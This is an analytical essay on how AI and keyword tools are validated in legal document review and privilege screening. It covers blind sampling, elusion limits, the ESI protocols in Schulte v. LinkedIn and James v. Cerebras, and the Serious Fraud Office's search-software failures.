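A second reading is good evidence only if the earlier answer did not influence the second reader. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers sample 1,600 of the documents that the AI discarded, and the sample contains about 61 responsive documents. A checker who recognises 80% of them without seeing the AI's labels will find 49, and the lawyers will estimate the AI's recall at about 92%, close to the true 90%. If she instead sees the label "not responsive" on every document and defers to the AI on half of those she would otherwise have caught, she will find about 24, and the estimate will rise to 96%. A larger sample would make the lawyers more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

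Grossman and Cormack compare such checkers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answers. They recommend mixing documents from the production with documents from every discard pile, and not telling the checker where each one came from. A checker given only discarded documents could guess how the AI had coded them, even with the labels hidden.

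Blind checking can make an honest review look worse. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each marks as responsive no more than about 70% of the documents the other does. A careful review checked by an independent reader may therefore score only about 70% recall, while a weaker one may score higher because its reviewers checked their own work. A judge who compared the two scores without asking who checked each review could prefer the weaker one.

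A blind checker still needs to understand the case. She can't recognise "Bob's list" as a competitor's prices if nobody has told her who Bob is, and she may need the rest of an email thread to see that someone was asking for legal advice. The team can give her that background while hiding the previous coding and the AI's reasons. But access restrictions may prevent this, for example if the thread is in a folder she isn't allowed to open. Two checkers who both lack the background may agree and still be wrong.

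The Redgrave test illustrates the risk of showing checkers the earlier answer during a second pass. The expert changed ten of his labels after reading the AI's reasons, and Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether those reasons were right.

### Why separation can be cheaper

Yang and colleagues compared the costs of one-phase reviews, such as continuous learning, and two-phase reviews, in which one group trains the model and another reads the documents it selects. They let the cost of reading a document vary by phase and by whether the document was responsive. They note that the senior lawyers who train a model may bill up to $1,000 an hour, while contract lawyers may cost about $40.

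If each training document costs ten times as much to read as a document in the second phase, reading another 200 training documents is worth the cost only if it improves the model enough that the second group has at least 2,000 fewer documents to read. Further training usually helps less as the model improves, so at some point it becomes cheaper to stop training and give the remaining documents to the second group.

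The researchers tested this by simulating reviews of 804,414 news articles and 274,124 emails to and from Jeb Bush when he was governor of Florida. Each review aimed for 80% recall. When every document cost the same to read, a common two-phase design cost 10% to 21% more on average than the usual one-phase method. When training was much more expensive, the two-phase reviews were cheaper. The researchers claim savings of up to 60% in the paper's summary, but the largest average saving over the usual one-phase method in their main results is 48%.

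These figures assume that teams stop training at the cheapest moment, which a real team could not identify in advance. The simulated reviewers also made no mistakes, because their answers came from the collections' existing labels. The costs leave out validation samples. In practice, separating the phases can make mistakes harder to correct, because a second-phase reviewer's corrections are no longer used to train the model.

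### Sending uncertain documents to lawyers

Software can also save lawyers' time by passing them only the documents it is unsure about. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, tried this on a synthetic collection of 5,000 documents that two attorneys had labelled for privilege. An AI agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified each document ten times. If its answers varied by more than a set threshold, it sent the document to an attorney, so lowering the threshold sent attorneys more documents.

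| Arrangement | Privileged documents wrongly cleared | Documents sent to attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 3.2% | 23.7% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.7% | 47.9% |
| Attorneys read everything | 0.4% | 100% |

At the middle threshold, the AI wrongly cleared 61% fewer privileged documents than it did alone, and attorneys read less than a quarter of the collection. The researchers claim this would save about 76% of attorney hours at a risk "comparable" to full manual review, but their own figures show a risk eight times as high. At the same review rate, the manufacturer's lawyers would have to read about 21,000 of its 90,000 documents for privilege, over four times the 5,000 in the earlier example.

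The percentages may not hold in a real case. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic documents may lack the jargon, odd attachments and complicated email chains of real collections. They don't report how often the two attorneys agreed. They also tested several safeguards together, so it is unclear how much the escalation rule contributed. They report 74% recall for the AI working alone. If that refers to privileged documents, the AI missed 26% of them, and the researchers don't explain why the AI wrongly cleared only 8.3%.

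Escalation also fails when the AI is consistently wrong. If it reads the sales director's email ten times and each time treats the pasted legal advice as ordinary business discussion, its answers don't vary, so no attorney sees the email. Lawyers would still need to check a sample of the documents the AI was confident about. On average, the agent working alone made its first error about three steps into a process of nearly eight, which is a reason to check its work before the end.

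### Who answers for the loss

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. In his view, people are still responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance.

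The manufacturer's 28,000 missing documents show the difficulty. Suppose the AI would find 90% of any responsive documents it received. Perfect search terms alone would then recover 18,000 of the missing documents, and a perfect AI alone would recover 8,000. Recovering the other 2,000 would require improving both stages. The lawyer who wrote the search terms and the one who wrote the AI's instructions could each truthfully say that perfect work on their part alone would not have recovered those 2,000.

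Separate stages also make it easier to plead ignorance. The person who wrote the AI's instructions never saw what the search terms excluded, and the person who wrote the search terms may not have known about the nickname. The lawyer who designed the workflow has a much weaker excuse, since she decided what each of them could see and whether anyone could report a problem. The problem of many hands is therefore more serious for a particular missing email than for the review as a whole.

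Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people may blame a human operator who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the system instead of the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

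Elish's description fits a contract reviewer who has about a minute to read an email and accepts the AI's wrong label. It fits the signing lawyer less well if she could have demanded better search terms or a sample from every pile. But if she receives only a finished validation report on the day the production is due, she too may take the blame for choices she had no real chance to change. Rule 26(g) directs sanctions at the signer or the client, but the contract reviewer could still lose her job.

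In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make a flawed system seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to show that proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

His criticism applies to some rules that sound strict. A firm could require a lawyer to read every document before it is produced and still miss all 28,000 responsive documents in the manufacturer's case, because none of them would reach her. But lawyers can test their oversight more easily than many government agencies can. They could plant 50 emails they know are privileged among the 85,000 unflagged documents and count how many the checks catch. This would test the checks only on the kinds of privileged email the lawyers had thought to plant.

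Defenders of staged review can reply to all three authors that named sign-offs and logs make it clear who is responsible. This is true if someone with the power to reopen earlier stages signs for the whole process, including its 72% recall. If people signed only for their own stages, nobody would be responsible for the 2,000 documents that required improvements at both stages.

Logs help only if they record the decisions that mattered. Sinha and colleagues say their system's log lets attorneys trace every privilege decision and satisfies the federal rules, but they tested neither claim. A log of individual coding decisions would show that the contract reviewer accepted a wrong label, but it might not show who approved the privilege screen without testing it. A log should also record any warnings people gave and who received them, since a supervising lawyer's responsibility can depend on what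 she knew while there was still time to act.

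## What court orders and negotiated protocols require

A careful lawyer can choose to sample every pile of documents and keep the checkers independent. The judge and the ESI protocol mainly determine whether her opponents can make her do this or see the results. An ESI protocol is the agreement or order that governs how the parties search, review and produce electronically stored information. Orders and protocols are good evidence of what lawyers will promise and judges will accept, but weak evidence of how well a review performs, because judges usually approve a method before it has produced any results and may never see them.

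### From Da Silva Moore to Broiler Chicken

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR). Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, says he held that lawyers could use TAR in suitable large cases if their process was reasonable and proportionate to the case and had proper quality control. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, quote his assurance that lawyers no longer needed to fear being the "guinea pig".

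Courts disagreed on how much a party using TAR had to reveal about it. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it settled law that a producing party may use TAR. But as Berman and colleagues note, he also wrote that decisions were split on transparency where the parties had not agreed to it, and another New York court described the same split in 2017.

*In re Broiler Chicken* (2018), a price-fixing case in an Illinois federal court, produced one of the most detailed protocols for validating a review. The order by Maura Grossman, the special master, required a party to draw random samples from the documents that reviewers marked responsive, those that reviewers rejected and those that the software excluded unread. The party then had to mix the samples and give them to a lawyer who knew the case. The lawyer coded every document without knowing which group it came from or how anyone had coded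 it before. Grossman's later sampling proposals with Cormack resemble this protocol.

The producing party then estimates recall from her decisions. It gives its opponents the results and any non-privileged responsive documents in the sample that the review missed. The two sides discuss whether the number and importance of the missed documents justify more searching, and can go to the special master if they disagree. The order also covered manual review, so a party could not avoid the test by having people read everything.

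This arrangement lets opponents find mistakes and seek corrections. It still relies on the producing party's own expert, who may read the requests narrowly, but opponents can see how she coded the sample.

### What LinkedIn told its opponents

The same question arose for generative AI in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. According to ComplexDiscovery, Premium subscribers sued LinkedIn in January 2022, alleging that it had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. A proposed settlement did not win preliminary approval in 2025, and the parties resumed exchanging documents.

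Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes an interim ESI order that the parties to a lawsuit negotiated in 2023. Paragraph 5(a) required a producing party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. The order did not address generative AI, and the plaintiffs did not try to amend it.

On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs its 25 search strings and disclosed that it would run Relativity aiR on the documents that matched. The plaintiffs asked for more information on 23 May. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that the AI would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each responsiveness category. The AI had 204,444 documents to classify.

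The plaintiffs now knew what LinkedIn had searched for and roughly how the review worked. In its answers, LinkedIn did not tell them what instructions the model had, how large the samples were, whether the checkers could see the AI's labels, or what it would do if the checkers found many mistakes.

The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from running search strings before the AI and to make it run the AI on all 19 custodians' files. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking the AI's predictions.

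### Why the court refused

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order signed on 30 June 2026. She treated Relativity aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so the 2023 TAR clause applied to it. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reads the order as holding generative AI to the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as any other review method.

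The plaintiffs argued that applying the search strings first "artificially" reduced the number of documents the AI would see. Any filter does this, as the manufacturer's example showed, but the plaintiffs did not identify anything wrong with these 25 strings. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), Beeler wrote that their concern might have been warranted if they had shown that the strings were too narrow. She also noted that they did not claim to have objected when LinkedIn disclosed the strings in May. She relied on *In re Biomet* (2013) and *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), which had allowed parties to run search terms before TAR.

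She also considered the cost. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the AI on everything would have meant processing and hosting several terabytes and paying people to review the results. She told the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides could not agree on changes. ComplexDiscovery knew of no further order on the strings by early August.

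This part of the ruling is fairly persuasive, because the plaintiffs had the search strings and could have pointed to a missing product name or nickname. But the cost of processing every file is a much weaker argument against checking a random sample of the documents the strings excluded. None of the plaintiffs' three requests was for such a sample. If they had asked for one, the court would have had to weigh the cost of reading perhaps 1,600 documents instead of processing terabytes.

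Beeler gave two reasons for refusing to order disclosure of the error rates. LinkedIn had already done more than the ESI order required, since paragraph 5(a) covered only the use of TAR and not its results. The plaintiffs were also seeking "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how an opponent looked for documents rather than evidence about the dispute itself. Quoting *Taylor v. Google* (2024), she wrote that courts disfavour such requests because they rarely bear on the merits or justify their cost. A party must first show, rather than speculate, that there is a specific deficiency in what its opponent produced.

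The only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was that the AI would review 204,444 documents. Beeler was right that this number proves little, since a set of that size could contain nearly all of LinkedIn's responsive documents or only half of them. But the plaintiffs needed measures such as elusion to find out which, and these were among the figures they were requesting. They could criticise the search strings because they had seen them, but they had no comparable way to criticise the AI's decisions.

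The plaintiffs also wanted text messages from all 19 custodians, but the parties had agreed in the ESI order to leave texts out unless the requesting side showed good cause. Minerva26 reports that most of the plaintiffs' evidence consisted of emails that mentioned texts, and that Beeler denied this request too.

### What the plaintiffs did not challenge

Commentators disagree about the significance of the plaintiffs' failure to contest AI making the final decision on responsiveness. Peck calls *Schulte* the first federal decision "accepting" generative AI in that role, although he acknowledges that nobody challenged it. Toal and colleagues, of the law firm Paul, Weiss, stress that the court did not expressly approve the use of AI. Their reading is safer because a judge who is not asked to rule on a practice has not heard the arguments against it, and the order does not bind other courts in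 any case.

The Justice Department's model agreement had already assumed the practice for technology-assisted review (TAR), so it was less new than some commentary suggests. But in TAR, lawyers guided the software with examples they had coded, while LinkedIn's lawyers could influence the model only through the prompt and any changes they made after seeing the samples.

The order contains very little about that influence and does not describe how LinkedIn handled privilege or confidentiality after the AI had decided which documents were responsive. Toal and colleagues argue that LinkedIn's use of the tool was defensible because of the process around it, "including sampling and validation", but the court relied on LinkedIn's description of that process and did not examine its results. *Schulte* is therefore evidence that a judge will accept a promise to check samples, but the order does not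 show what the samples contained or whether LinkedIn's lawyers acted on them.

### The bargain in Cerebras

About a week later, another magistrate judge in the same district, Robert Illman, approved a protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that contained much of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs had failed to get. In that case, authors allege that Cerebras, best known for its AI chips, trained language models on pirated books. The parties negotiated the protocol, starting from the court's model order.

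Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* gives the most detailed account. She is a discovery lawyer and runs Minerva26, which sells a research platform on discovery law. The protocol she describes has separate rules for search terms, technology-assisted review (TAR) and "AI responsiveness review". The last category covers language models and several other technologies when a party uses them to decide whether to produce, withhold or redact a document.

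A party that chooses AI review must give its opponents a written plan that identifies the model, its version and where it runs, explains how the party chose the documents for the AI, and lists any file types the AI could not handle. The party must also disclose every prompt. As eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) explains, it must send the other side any revised prompt within three business days, with the changes marked. A party may withhold a genuinely proprietary prompt, but must log it and let opposing lawyers inspect it.

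The party must also disclose who designed and validated the system, their qualifications, who oversaw the review and how many documents people read. People must confirm privilege determinations and check for misclassification, invented content and summaries that leave out too much. The party must keep records of each version of the prompt. If someone later asks why the AI rejected a sales director's email, these records could help show who wrote the instruction that caused the rejection and whether anyone had tested it.

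The requirement that people confirm privilege offers less protection if they check only the documents the AI flagged, because they would not see the privileged emails it missed.

The protocol also covers stacked filters. A party that wants to run search terms and then AI on the same documents must say so in advance, discuss it with its opponents and compare the number of documents found with and without the extra filter. The requesting party may also sample what the filters excluded. In the manufacturer's case, such sampling could have led the customers to the 20,000 responsive documents that the search terms removed.

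| | *Schulte* | *Cerebras* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Ruling on a dispute under a 2023 protocol | Agreement approved by a judge |
| Prompts | Plaintiffs did not ask the court for them | Disclosed, with changes sent within three business days |
| Error rates | Court refused to order disclosure | Recall, precision and elusion disclosed |
| People checking the AI | Court refused to order disclosure of their number | Who they are and how many documents they read |
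| Documents excluded before AI review | Parties told to discuss the search strings | Requesting party may sample them |
| If the sample goes badly | No agreed threshold | Parties must discuss and correct the review if elusion exceeds 3% |

Judges Illman and Beeler could well agree about whether generative AI is a kind of TAR. Illman approved an agreement that nobody opposed, while Beeler had to apply an older clause to a technology the clause did not mention. Minerva26 therefore overstates the contrast when it presents the two cases as showing "opposite instincts" on the question.

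### What the 3% limit would catch

The Cerebras protocol requires a sample of the documents that the AI rejected, large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which comes to about 2,400 documents. Twigger points out that many TAR reviews use a margin of five points, which needs about a sixth as many. She calls the 3% limit on elusion "pretty aggressive" and notes that courts have generally treated recall of 70% to 80% as defensible.

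Whether a 3% elusion limit is demanding depends on how many responsive documents there are and how large the discard pile is. In the manufacturer's review, the AI found 90% of the responsive documents it received, but its elusion rate was 3.8%, so it would probably exceed the limit. The search terms would meet the same limit with an elusion rate of 2.9%, even though they found only 80%.

The elusion limit would be even easier to meet in a collection with few responsive documents, like the one in the first worked example, where elusion was only 0.8% despite the low recall. The Cerebras parties must also report recall, so their opponents could spot low recall, but only elusion triggers the duty to correct the review. A limit on recall would have been more useful, although the parties would need larger samples to estimate recall precisely when responsive documents are rare.

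The duty to correct the review is still valuable because, even in a one-way workflow, the parties would have to talk and the producing side would have to act if the elusion rate were high.

### Why anyone would agree to this

Twigger says that when she read the protocol, she thought she would never agree to any of it. The federal rules did not require Cerebras to hand over its prompts or error rates, and lawyers usually try to protect such information as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that opponents normally cannot see.

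Her best guess is that the lawyers wanted to avoid a long series of disputes. Cerebras's law firm also represents OpenAI in similar copyright cases. By her account, OpenAI fought over disclosure in those cases, lost most of the fights and had to hand over the information anyway. A detailed agreement may be cheaper than arguing each point before a judge. Her explanation is plausible, but the protocol is too recent to show whether it has prevented any disputes.

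The agreement also adds to the risk of sanctions that Rule 26(g) already creates. Once a judge approves a protocol, its promises become part of a court order, and a party that breaks them risks sanctions under Rule 37(b). A team that forgets to send a revised prompt within three days could breach the order even if the new prompt improved the review. Twigger wonders whether a party must also report each of a vendor's model updates, which could come almost daily.

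Under the protocol, lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything they produce. This can hardly be a guarantee that no responsive document is missing, since the parties have also agreed to a 3% limit that allows some misses. The wording still appears stricter than Rule 26(g).

### What judges have required without agreement

Minerva26 concludes from *Schulte* that a party should negotiate for validation results at the start because a judge will not order their disclosure later. The advice is sensible, but Minerva26 overstates how reluctant judges are to order disclosure.

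In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued companies that had built or used an image generator. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), the parties could not agree on an ESI protocol and left the court to resolve their differences. The defendants' draft did not mention validation. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* quotes the court's response that a protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". The artists did not have to show a deficiency in the defendants' production first. They wanted rules for a future review, whereas the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted to examine a review that an existing order already covered.

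A judge may also order disclosure once a review is under way. Berman and colleagues report that in *FTC v. Uber*, the Federal Trade Commission objected to the scope of what Uber was producing. On 2 July 2026, two days after Beeler signed her order, a court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the TAR training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

That sample would let the Commission see what Uber's reviewers had taught the software to reject. If they had interpreted the requests too narrowly, the software would have repeated their mistake across the whole collection. A generative AI review may have no training documents to sample, so the prompt is the closest equivalent. But a prompt also contains the lawyers' description of the case, and Berman and colleagues say it is still uncertain whether courts will protect prompts the way they protect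 firms' written instructions to human reviewers. They raise the same question about the AI's explanations for each document.

The ruling is consistent with *Schulte* because the Commission had objected to what Uber was producing, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs relied on a document count. It shows that much may depend on the kind of evidence a party requests. Opponents can use a sample of rejected documents to judge the decisions for themselves, but an elusion rate reflects the producing party's own view of what is responsive.

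Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been more cautious about replacing human reviewers. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), it declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, relying on an account by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal did not consider the technology experimental or generally inappropriate where it assists human review and people check it rigorously. The tribunal questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case. It accepted AI as an aid to human reviewers, a more limited role than the one LinkedIn gave it.

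### Whether opponents should see the results

Producing parties argue that they know their own files best and should be free to choose how to search them. Their lawyers already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and opponents did not usually receive error rates when people reviewed all the documents. Toal and colleagues say that general unease about a process should not entitle anyone to inspect it. If it did, every case could lead to separate litigation over the document review.

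They also worry that AI will increase what others expect of them. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that prosecutors often ask for details of a company's TAR protocol and sometimes insist that it use generative AI before narrowing the documents with search terms. The firm replies that collecting and storing data is still expensive, and that companies use AI to reduce the cost of discovery, not to widen its scope. A company under criminal investigation usually wants to appear cooperative, so it may find such a request harder to refuse than LinkedIn did.

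Blind checking can also make a careful review look statistically worse than it is, so a producing party could reasonably fear that opponents would present 70% recall from an honest review as a failure.

Requesting parties mainly object that the rule against discovery on discovery is close to circular. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the documents needed to measure elusion, yet requesting parties must identify a specific gap before they can ask for the measurement. It suggests that they compare the production with other sources and look for missing custodians or incomplete email threads.

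This rule works for some documents but is least helpful for purely internal messages, which may be where people write most candidly. If the manufacturer's sales director had written to the competitor, the competitor might produce its own copy, and the customers could ask why the manufacturer had not. But he wrote to a colleague and copied in the company's lawyer, so there may be no copy outside the company. The customers could show a specific deficiency only if someone inside the company told them about the email or another document mentioned it.

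The work of measuring the error rate is a weak reason to withhold it. At the 40 to 70 documents an hour that McQuillen and McCann estimate, one person could read 2,400 documents, the size of the Cerebras sample, in about 34 to 60 hours. LinkedIn had already said that people were checking samples, so disclosing the results would have required little extra reading. The argument that might follow is a more serious concern, but a judge can limit it by deciding in advance what result would justify more work.

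Disclosing prompts is harder to justify, because a detailed prompt may show which facts a lawyer considers important and which she hopes are irrelevant, while error rates reveal little about her strategy. eDiscovery Today found it surprising that the Cerebras parties had agreed to exchange their prompts. Opponents can learn most of what they need from a sound test of the results, and a judge could order disclosure of the prompt if the test went badly.

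For the test to be useful, opponents need to know which piles the samples came from, how many documents each contained and whether the checkers could see the AI's labels, as well as the resulting percentage. The parties should also agree on the test's design before the review begins. If lawyers had to disclose only the tests they ran, they would have a reason to run fewer, or to sample only the pile where they expected a good result.

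Not every requesting party can negotiate such terms. Twigger warns that only well-funded parties with sophisticated vendors could comply with the Cerebras protocol, and many people who represent themselves would struggle to understand it. In a class action against a large company, the plaintiffs tend to have few documents of their own, so they can accept strict rules for both sides with little extra work. The company bears most of the burden and has less reason to agree, though Cerebras did. If a defendant refuses, the plaintiffs' best chance is to ask the judge to require validation in the protocol before the review starts, as the court in *Andersen* was willing to do.

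## How investigators are kept away from privileged documents

In a civil case, the manufacturer's own lawyers remove privileged documents before the customers' lawyers see anything. In a criminal case, investigators may seize the sales director's laptop with the company lawyer's advice still on it. They have no right to read privileged documents, so they can't go through the files themselves to find out which ones are privileged.

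Someone else therefore has to sort the documents first. In England, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, divides this work between its technical staff and outside lawyers. In the United States, prosecutors often use a filter team of government lawyers and agents who are not working on the investigation. In both systems, investigators see only the documents released to them.

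### Quarantine in *McKenzie*

The High Court's *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016) describes in detail the SFO's procedure for handling privileged material. The SFO was investigating Colin McKenzie, a company director, for suspected bribery over a $54 million contract, and held several of his phones and computers. In August 2015 it told his solicitors that one phone might contain privileged material and asked them for search terms to find it. They replied that all the devices contained such material, but refused to supply any search terms because they considered the procedure unlawful.

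The SFO's handbook set out these steps:

1. The digital forensic unit copied the device onto the SFO's review software, Autonomy. If the contents might include privileged material, the SFO blocked the investigators' access to them.
2. The head of the case team asked the owner or the owner's lawyers for search terms.
3. A separate technical team ran the terms, and the software moved the matching files to a folder that the investigators could not open.
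4. A lawyer from outside the SFO read those files and decided which were privileged.
5. The technical team released only the non-privileged material to the investigators.

This system used keyword search, not AI. A technician typed in the terms, and the software found the matching files without anyone having to open them.

McKenzie argued that independent IT specialists should separate the files before the SFO kept any copy. Lord Justice Burnett dismissed the claim because he saw "a world of difference" between identifying a document as potentially privileged and determining that it is. A lawyer has to consider a document's content and context closely to decide whether it is privileged, but a technician can isolate it just by running a search. SFO employees who had no part in the investigation could therefore isolate the files, but an outside lawyer had to decide whether they were privileged.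 In a 2012 case, the court had already ruled that the SFO's own lawyers were not independent enough to make that decision.

Some technical staff could still open the quarantined folder and read its contents. The SFO gave evidence that they needed this access only to check that files had loaded properly. McKenzie's barrister pointed out that these staff worked in the same building as the investigators, on different floors. Burnett called the risk of a leak "fanciful". He reasoned that no procedure can completely prevent a deliberate breach, and that outside contractors would not obviously behave any better.

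He also applied a less demanding standard than McKenzie wanted. A solicitor who wants to act against a former client must show there is no real risk of the client's secrets reaching the wrong people. An investigating body only needs a system that "can reasonably be expected to ensure" that investigators don't read potentially privileged documents before an independent lawyer has reviewed them. Anyone who challenges the system has to show why it falls short.

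Under the Attorney General's guidelines, people who deal with privileged material must record how they handled it, who had access and what they decided. Burnett added that agencies need clear guidance on what to do if an investigator reads such material by accident. The investigator should report it, and the agency may have to take that person off the case. Some technicians could open the folder and McKenzie could not watch it himself, so an access log would be his best evidence of whether anyone had looked inside.

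### Documents the search misses

The difference between isolating documents and deciding whether they are privileged is less clear for documents that the search misses. Suppose the SFO seizes 1,000,000 of the manufacturer's documents, of which 10,000 are privileged. The search terms pick out 50,000 documents, including 9,000 of the privileged ones, and an independent lawyer reads all 50,000. The other 1,000 go to the investigators without any lawyer having considered them. For those documents, the search result is in effect the decision that they are not privileged. The sales director's email, which contains pasted advice but no lawyer's name, could easily be one of them.

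Burnett's reasoning suggests that the law requires a reasonable system, not a perfect one. The suspect's lawyers can make the filter considerably better than one the government designs alone, because they know who gave the legal advice and what names people used for them. But this depends on the suspect having lawyers who are willing to help, and McKenzie's refused.

### What moved to software after Rolls-Royce

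The SFO first used AI to screen for privilege in its investigation of Rolls-Royce. According to Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers*, the software analysed an estimated 30 million documents and could process more than half a million a day. At that rate, the whole collection would take about two months. Independent barristers had previously done this initial screening. In 2018 the SFO bought a new review platform, OpenText's Axcelerate, and began using it for all new cases.

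Specialist barristers still decide whether quarantined documents are privileged, even after the change, according to HMCPSI's *Serious Fraud Office* (2024), a report by the inspectorate for prosecution services. The SFO's technical staff still use search terms such as solicitors' details to find those documents, and often agree the terms with the defence. In the Rolls-Royce case, software took over the search for documents that might be privileged.

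In *Will Artificial Intelligence result in artificial disclosure?*, the barrister Peter Caldwell argued that Rolls-Royce was an unusually easy test. The company was cooperating in the hope of a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions. It had handed over its own documents and knew what was in them, whereas most people accused of fraud have no such access. Caldwell also objected that the defence has little chance of checking software that learns as it searches, whereas prosecutors can tell the defence which keywords they used in a keyword search.

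His second objection is weaker if someone entitled to see privileged material, such as the company's own lawyer or an independent one, can check a sample of the documents the software cleared. In Legal Futures' report, the SFO made claims about the software's speed but did not say how many privileged documents it had missed.

The reasoning in *McKenzie* is also hard to apply to AI. Software that flags documents by their meaning takes some account of content and context, which Burnett treated as the lawyer's job. It is probably still isolating documents if it only adds to those the lawyer reads, but it comes much closer to deciding privilege if it removes documents that a keyword search would have sent to the lawyer.

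The SFO remained accountable throughout, because the duty in *McKenzie* falls on the authority that seized the documents, and buying software does not transfer that duty to the supplier. The independent lawyer is responsible for her decisions on the documents she receives, but can hardly be held responsible for documents the software never sent her. Using outside barristers doesn't relieve the SFO of responsibility for the wider case either. HMCPSI's *An inspection of the use of counsel in the Serious Fraud Office* (2026), which covered work before charge, found no instance of the SFO giving up responsibility for key decisions.

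### The fault in the older software

The SFO kept using Autonomy on older cases, and a problem with its searches emerged during the prosecution of three former employees of the security company G4S. Prosecutors accused them of giving the Ministry of Justice false information about the cost of electronic monitoring. The case involved several million documents, and the SFO used search terms to find material it might have to disclose to the defence.

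In Autonomy, a search for a word could miss it if a full stop or colon came immediately afterwards, so a search for "invoice" could find the word in the middle of a sentence but miss it at the end. HMCPSI found that the software was working as designed and that the SFO's internal guidance explained the rule. But some of the people who needed to know the rule did not, and the others had not realised how it could affect the searches. Nobody checked the search terms well enough in 2020 to notice the problem.

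The defence team exposed the fault, according to Shahid, a journalist writing in the *Law Gazette*. The defence's own proposed search terms had suffered from the same problem. In September 2022 the judge ordered the SFO to run most of the searches again. The SFO dropped the case in March 2023, by which time the defendants had been under investigation or prosecution for much of a decade. HMCPSI blamed poor planning, missing records and constant changes of staff, including five heads of the case team, as well as the search fault.

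The SFO then had to consider whether the fault had affected earlier convictions. Its director of operations, Luxton (2026), reported in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that the SFO had identified 66 conviction cases and had three left to check. She said it had found nothing to cast doubt on any conviction. In reply to a freedom of information request, the SFO said it had rerun searches in four cases, all of which had led to prison sentences. The new searches found 23,648 more items, and the SFO concluded that none of them undermined a conviction.

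The SFO made that judgement itself and said the law did not allow it to let outside parties decide for it, but there is some outside scrutiny. Wagstaff's *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, the SFO's 2025 account of the exercise, describes input from HMCPSI, the Attorney General's Office and an independent oversight group. A defendant who disagrees with the result can also go to the Criminal Cases Review Commission.

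Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence solicitor in the G4S case, told Shahid that the SFO had resisted rerunning searches in the reviews he knew about. The SFO replied that it had corrected the terms wherever it needed to repeat a search. Its conclusions would be more convincing if an outside lawyer had read a sample of the 23,648 items. That lawyer would not need to take the final decision.

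A separate fault involved container files, such as zipped folders. In a bribery case against former executives of London Mining, Autonomy had failed to process more than 40 of them, containing about 600,000 items. A defence solicitor writing in the Law Gazette says the files then went untouched for years. The SFO told the defence about the fault in late 2025 and dropped the case in February 2026. Luxton estimated that the problem might affect about 20 cases.

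The SFO says that neither fault affects Axcelerate, its newer software, but Axcelerate has had other problems. Wagstaff reported that staff had found an "encoding issue" that affected how some words appeared in Axcelerate documents. It took some months to correct. Replacing the software removes a particular fault, but staff still need to understand how the new search works and test it on documents whose contents they know.

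The published updates are about material that might have helped defendants, and they don't report whether the punctuation fault also let privileged documents through to investigators. But under the procedure in *McKenzie*, the SFO also used Autonomy for privilege searches, and the independent lawyer would not have received any document those searches missed. If a technician searched for a solicitor called Patel without allowing for punctuation, the software could have missed an email whose only mention of her was "I asked Patel."

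### Fisher's recommendations

The government had meanwhile asked Jonathan Fisher KC to review the rules on disclosure in criminal cases. His report, *Disclosure in the Digital Age*, published in March 2025, made 45 recommendations, including a cross-agency protocol on the ethical and appropriate use of AI. Capital Law's *Independent review on disclosure report* explains that Fisher also proposed a working group of investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to consider the available technology.

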